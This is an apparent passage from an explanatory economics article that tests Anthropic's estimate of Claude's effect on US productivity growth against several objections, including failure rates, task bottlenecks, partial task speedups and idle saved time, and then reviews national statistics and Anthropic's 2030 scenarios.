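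## Which objections change the estimate, and by how much?

Most of the main objections would each cut the 1.8 points by a third or more. The table shows the estimate that remains after each one. The first two rows use Anthropic's recalculations, and the other figures use the earlier shortcut, in which 11% of US work becomes five times faster.

| Objection | Aimed at | Gain that remains, points a year |
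|---|---|---|
| Claude sometimes fails | this study | 1.2 (Claude.ai) or 1.0 (API) |
| Slow tasks hold back the whole job | this type of calculation | 0.7 to 0.9, or about 1.3 if workers can move their hours |
| AI speeds up only part of each O*NET task | this study | 0.6 to 0.9 if it speeds up half, 0.1 to 0.2 if a tenth |
| Savings at work are smaller than savings in chats | this study | 0.3 to 0.5 |
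| Workers don't turn the saved time into output | this type of calculation | depends on how much time they lose |

The corrections overlap, so multiplying them all together would cut the estimate too far. Savings measured in workplaces, for example, already reflect the time people lose to AI's mistakes.

### Work that Claude gets wrong

The original calculation counts the full time saving for every conversation, even if Claude's work was useless. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues had Claude judge whether it had completed each task, and multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate on it. The estimate fell from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. They point out that even 1.0 would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

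These reductions imply average success rates of about 67% on Claude.ai and 56% on the API. In the API data, success falls from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Success falls much more slowly with task length on Claude.ai, perhaps because users there can correct Claude as they go.

The adjustment may still be too small, because it leaves out the time a user spends with Claude on a failed attempt before doing the work alone. Suppose an 84-minute job takes 17 minutes with Claude, but Claude fails one time in three and the user notices only at the end. Out of three jobs, two take 17 minutes each and the third takes 101 (17 + 84), so the average is 45 minutes. The speedup is then 1.9 times instead of five, and the gain is about 0.7 points a year.

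That case is pessimistic, since a failed draft often contains something useful and people learn which jobs not to give to Claude. Appel and colleagues make a similar argument for their simpler method. They say that multiplying the gain by the success rate is reasonable if AI can do some parts of a task but not others and workers use it only where it helps.

A bigger weakness is that Claude grades its own work from the transcript alone, which doesn't show whether the code later broke or the client rejected the memo. People also tend to avoid tasks they expect AI to fail at, so success rates would probably be lower if people used it for all their tasks. Newer models should raise success rates, though.

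### Slow tasks that hold back the rest

When AI speeds up lesson planning but not teaching, Hulten's formula assumes that extra lesson plans can substitute fairly well for extra teaching. If they can't, the gain is smaller. This objection applies equally to Acemoglu's estimate and Anthropic's, although it matters less when the savings are small.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. An elasticity of 1 gives the original 1.8 points. Below 1, the slow tasks hold back the whole job, and above 1, workers gain extra by concentrating on what AI has made fast. At the suggestion of the economist Pascual Restrepo, Appel and colleagues recalculated the gain for different elasticities within each occupation, using this formula:

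speedup of the job = (sum over all tasks of time share × speedup^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

The shortcut reproduces their results well. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the overall speedup is 1 / (0.11/5 + 0.89) ≈ 1.096. Its logarithm is 0.092, or 0.9 points a year over ten years. At an elasticity of 1.5, ρ is 1/3, the speedup is 1.253, and the gain is 2.3 points a year.

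| Elasticity | Claude.ai | API | Shortcut, hours fixed | Shortcut, hours free to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The last column matters because Anthropic's formula keeps the hours on each task fixed. Workers who spent 11 hours in every 100 on the faster tasks still do, and produce five times as much output that they have little use for. A sensible worker would cut those 11 hours to about five and spend the hours saved on the slow tasks. The right formula then replaces ρ with the elasticity minus 1, which gives 1 / (0.11/√5 + 0.89)² ≈ 1.134, or 1.3 points a year.

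If hours can move freely between tasks, bottlenecks alone can't push the gain below 0.9 percentage points a year, even if extra work on one task can't substitute for work on another. The old workload would take 91.2 hours instead of 100, leaving 8.8 hours to do more of everything. In practice, only some hours can move this way. A programmer who finishes early may still have to wait for a colleague's review.

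There is little evidence for an elasticity of 0.5. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the same value in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper that McCrory co-wrote. They trace it to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, which is weak evidence about tasks within one job, and they note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

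When Appel and colleagues combined the elasticity of 0.5 with success rates, the gain came to 0.8 percentage points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. Including the success rates lowers the gain by only another 0.1 points because, once slow tasks limit a job, the exact speed of the fast ones hardly matters.

### Speeding up only part of a task

In May 2026, METR pointed out that people change what they do once AI speeds up some of their work, which neither of these adjustments addresses. Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour, and AI halves the time for a pull request. The old workload now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. If the engineer keeps dividing the day equally, the new workload is four documents and eight pull requests, which would once have taken 12 hours, a gain of 50%. The increase in the value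 of the engineer's work should lie between the two, because the first figure ignores the benefit of switching to faster work and the second includes pull requests that were not worth doing when each took an hour.

Updating Anthropic's weights, which come from the mix of tasks people did before AI sped some of them up, would add little to its estimate. Hulten's formula already accounts for people doing more of the faster tasks, although METR says one might expect the old weights to make the estimate too low.

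METR nevertheless thinks the estimate is probably too high, because a single O*NET task covers many pieces of work. One task for secretaries includes invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. A user who gives Claude the source material and asks for a memo may well save 80% of the time. But Anthropic applies that saving to all the time secretaries spend on the task, including memos that can't be written until someone has made phone calls and managers have settled a disagreement.

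If AI makes one hour in ten of memo writing five times faster, ten hours of the work fall to 9.2. They would fall to 2 only if AI sped up all of it. If AI sped up a tenth of every task in the sample, the national gain would be only 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. If it sped up half of each task, the gain would be 0.6 to 0.9 points. The higher figure in each range assumes that people do more of the faster work. METR doesn't estimate the true share, and it can't be worked out from the conversations, which contain only the work that people brought to Claude. The share could also grow as models improve, but this is potentially the most damaging objection, because nothing in the method limits how large the error could be.

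People also use AI for work they would never have done without it, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". Suppose an AI agent takes an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a programmer 40 hours but is worth only two hours of the programmer's usual work. An estimate based on the transcript would show a 40-fold speedup, but the value of that hour has only doubled. Tamkin and McCrory use medians, which limits the effect of a few such projects but would not help if these projects made up most of the conversations on a task.

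Such extra work can still be worth something. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Alex Imas, describes a study of book publishing by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel. New releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and their average quality fell, but Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, could eventually rise by 25% to 50%. That is far less than the growth in new releases, so counting books would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

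### Saved time that never becomes output

If workers idled away half of the 8.8% of working time that AI would free, roughly half of the gain would disappear.

Evidence on what happens to saved time comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked large surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. They put the average time saving at 3% and found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. In the updated paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), they rule out effects larger than 2% after two years. The result also holds for heavy users, early adopters and workers who report large gains. But they find that people who adopt chatbots change occupations and rearrange their tasks.

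The study measures pay and hours rather than output, so it doesn't show that the saved time was wasted. A firm could sell more and keep the proceeds without changing its workers' pay or hours, and Humlum and Vestergaard say that little of the productivity gain reaches wages. The 3% time saving is more useful here. If everyone saved that much time and used it productively, it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. But that saving reflects how people used older chatbots, while Anthropic's estimate is for full adoption.

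Firms report small effects too. Imas cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% saw no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5 percentage points a year. Imas also describes a more encouraging study of more than 12,000 European firms, which estimates that adopting AI raises labor productivity by 4%.

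### What US statistics show so far

US productivity growth has picked up since 2022, and economists disagree about whether AI is responsible. Imas reports that Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman see signs of AI's effect in the national figures, and that Furman had previously been skeptical.

Philip Luck takes the opposite view in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published in July 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Output has grown at about its earlier pace while hours worked have grown much more slowly. Luck tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one built from about two million Claude conversations. None predicted which industries would have slower growth in hours after 2022 or faster productivity growth up to 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept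 through 2021 did predict the slowdown in hours. Luck concludes that firms have mostly been shedding labor they hoarded during the pandemic, which would make the productivity gain temporary.

Economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the quarter of sectors that used AI most in 2022 with the rest (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). Relative to earlier trends, total factor productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in the AI-intensive group after 2021, and labor productivity grew about 1 point faster. But when they chose the group by AI use in 2018 instead, neither difference was statistically significant.

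Generative AI probably explains little of this result, because the data end in 2023, ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and only 5.2% of companies reported using any kind of AI in 2022. Highfill and Samuels call their findings preliminary.

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls the question open in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group. Sectors that use more AI have seen a larger pickup in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be chance. It is more than twice as strong without retail, which uses little AI and had a large acceleration, but Syverson warns against simply leaving retail out. He also notes that the national acceleration began when AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it alone.

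None of this can refute Anthropic's figure, which describes what would happen if the whole economy adopted AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for about 10% of the work it could affect. Even if Tamkin and McCrory were exactly right, AI would then have raised output per hour by only about 1.8% in total, or half a point a year since late 2022. Luck finds that growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 points a year over roughly the same period, which could easily hide an effect of that size. Because the expected effect so far is so small, the recent acceleration is also weak support for the estimate.

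Syverson gives another reason for caution, the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a major new technology spend time on training and reorganization. Statistics count those hours as an input but don't count the better-run organization as an output, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. For earlier technologies, Syverson and two co-authors found that productivity could be understated for more than a decade. Weak measured growth in the early years therefore wouldn't rule out Anthropic's estimate, or a much lower or higher one.

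### Anthropic's move to scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic published a range of scenarios for 2030, in which Korinek and colleagues start with the assumption that AI saves 26% to 36% of the time on each task done with it (a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms). They base this on field trials and the experience of leading firms, and describe the logarithmic gain as about a quarter of the 1.6 that Tamkin and McCrory had estimated from conversations. With that smaller gain and the original 11% coverage, the estimate would fall from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 0.3 and 0.5.

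This large correction comes from a team that includes one of the original authors, but it is an assumption rather than a new measurement. Some of the evidence behind it, including the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, comes from older AI models, so the scenarios differ in how far the gain grows by 2030.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
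| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving on work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The model also separates the kinds of work AI can affect from the share of that work people do with it, a distinction close to the one METR had asked for. In the substantial scenario, people or firms use AI for 12% of all work, almost the same as the 11% in the original estimate. Yet TFP rises by only 3.1%, compared with 10.6% in Anthropic's earlier calculation, mainly because the saving on each task is much smaller. GDP rises by more than TFP because AI systems take over much of the work outright and firms invest heavily in the equipment to run them.

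Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. In *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the model, Anthropic thanks 18 economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, for comments on a draft and says it did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.
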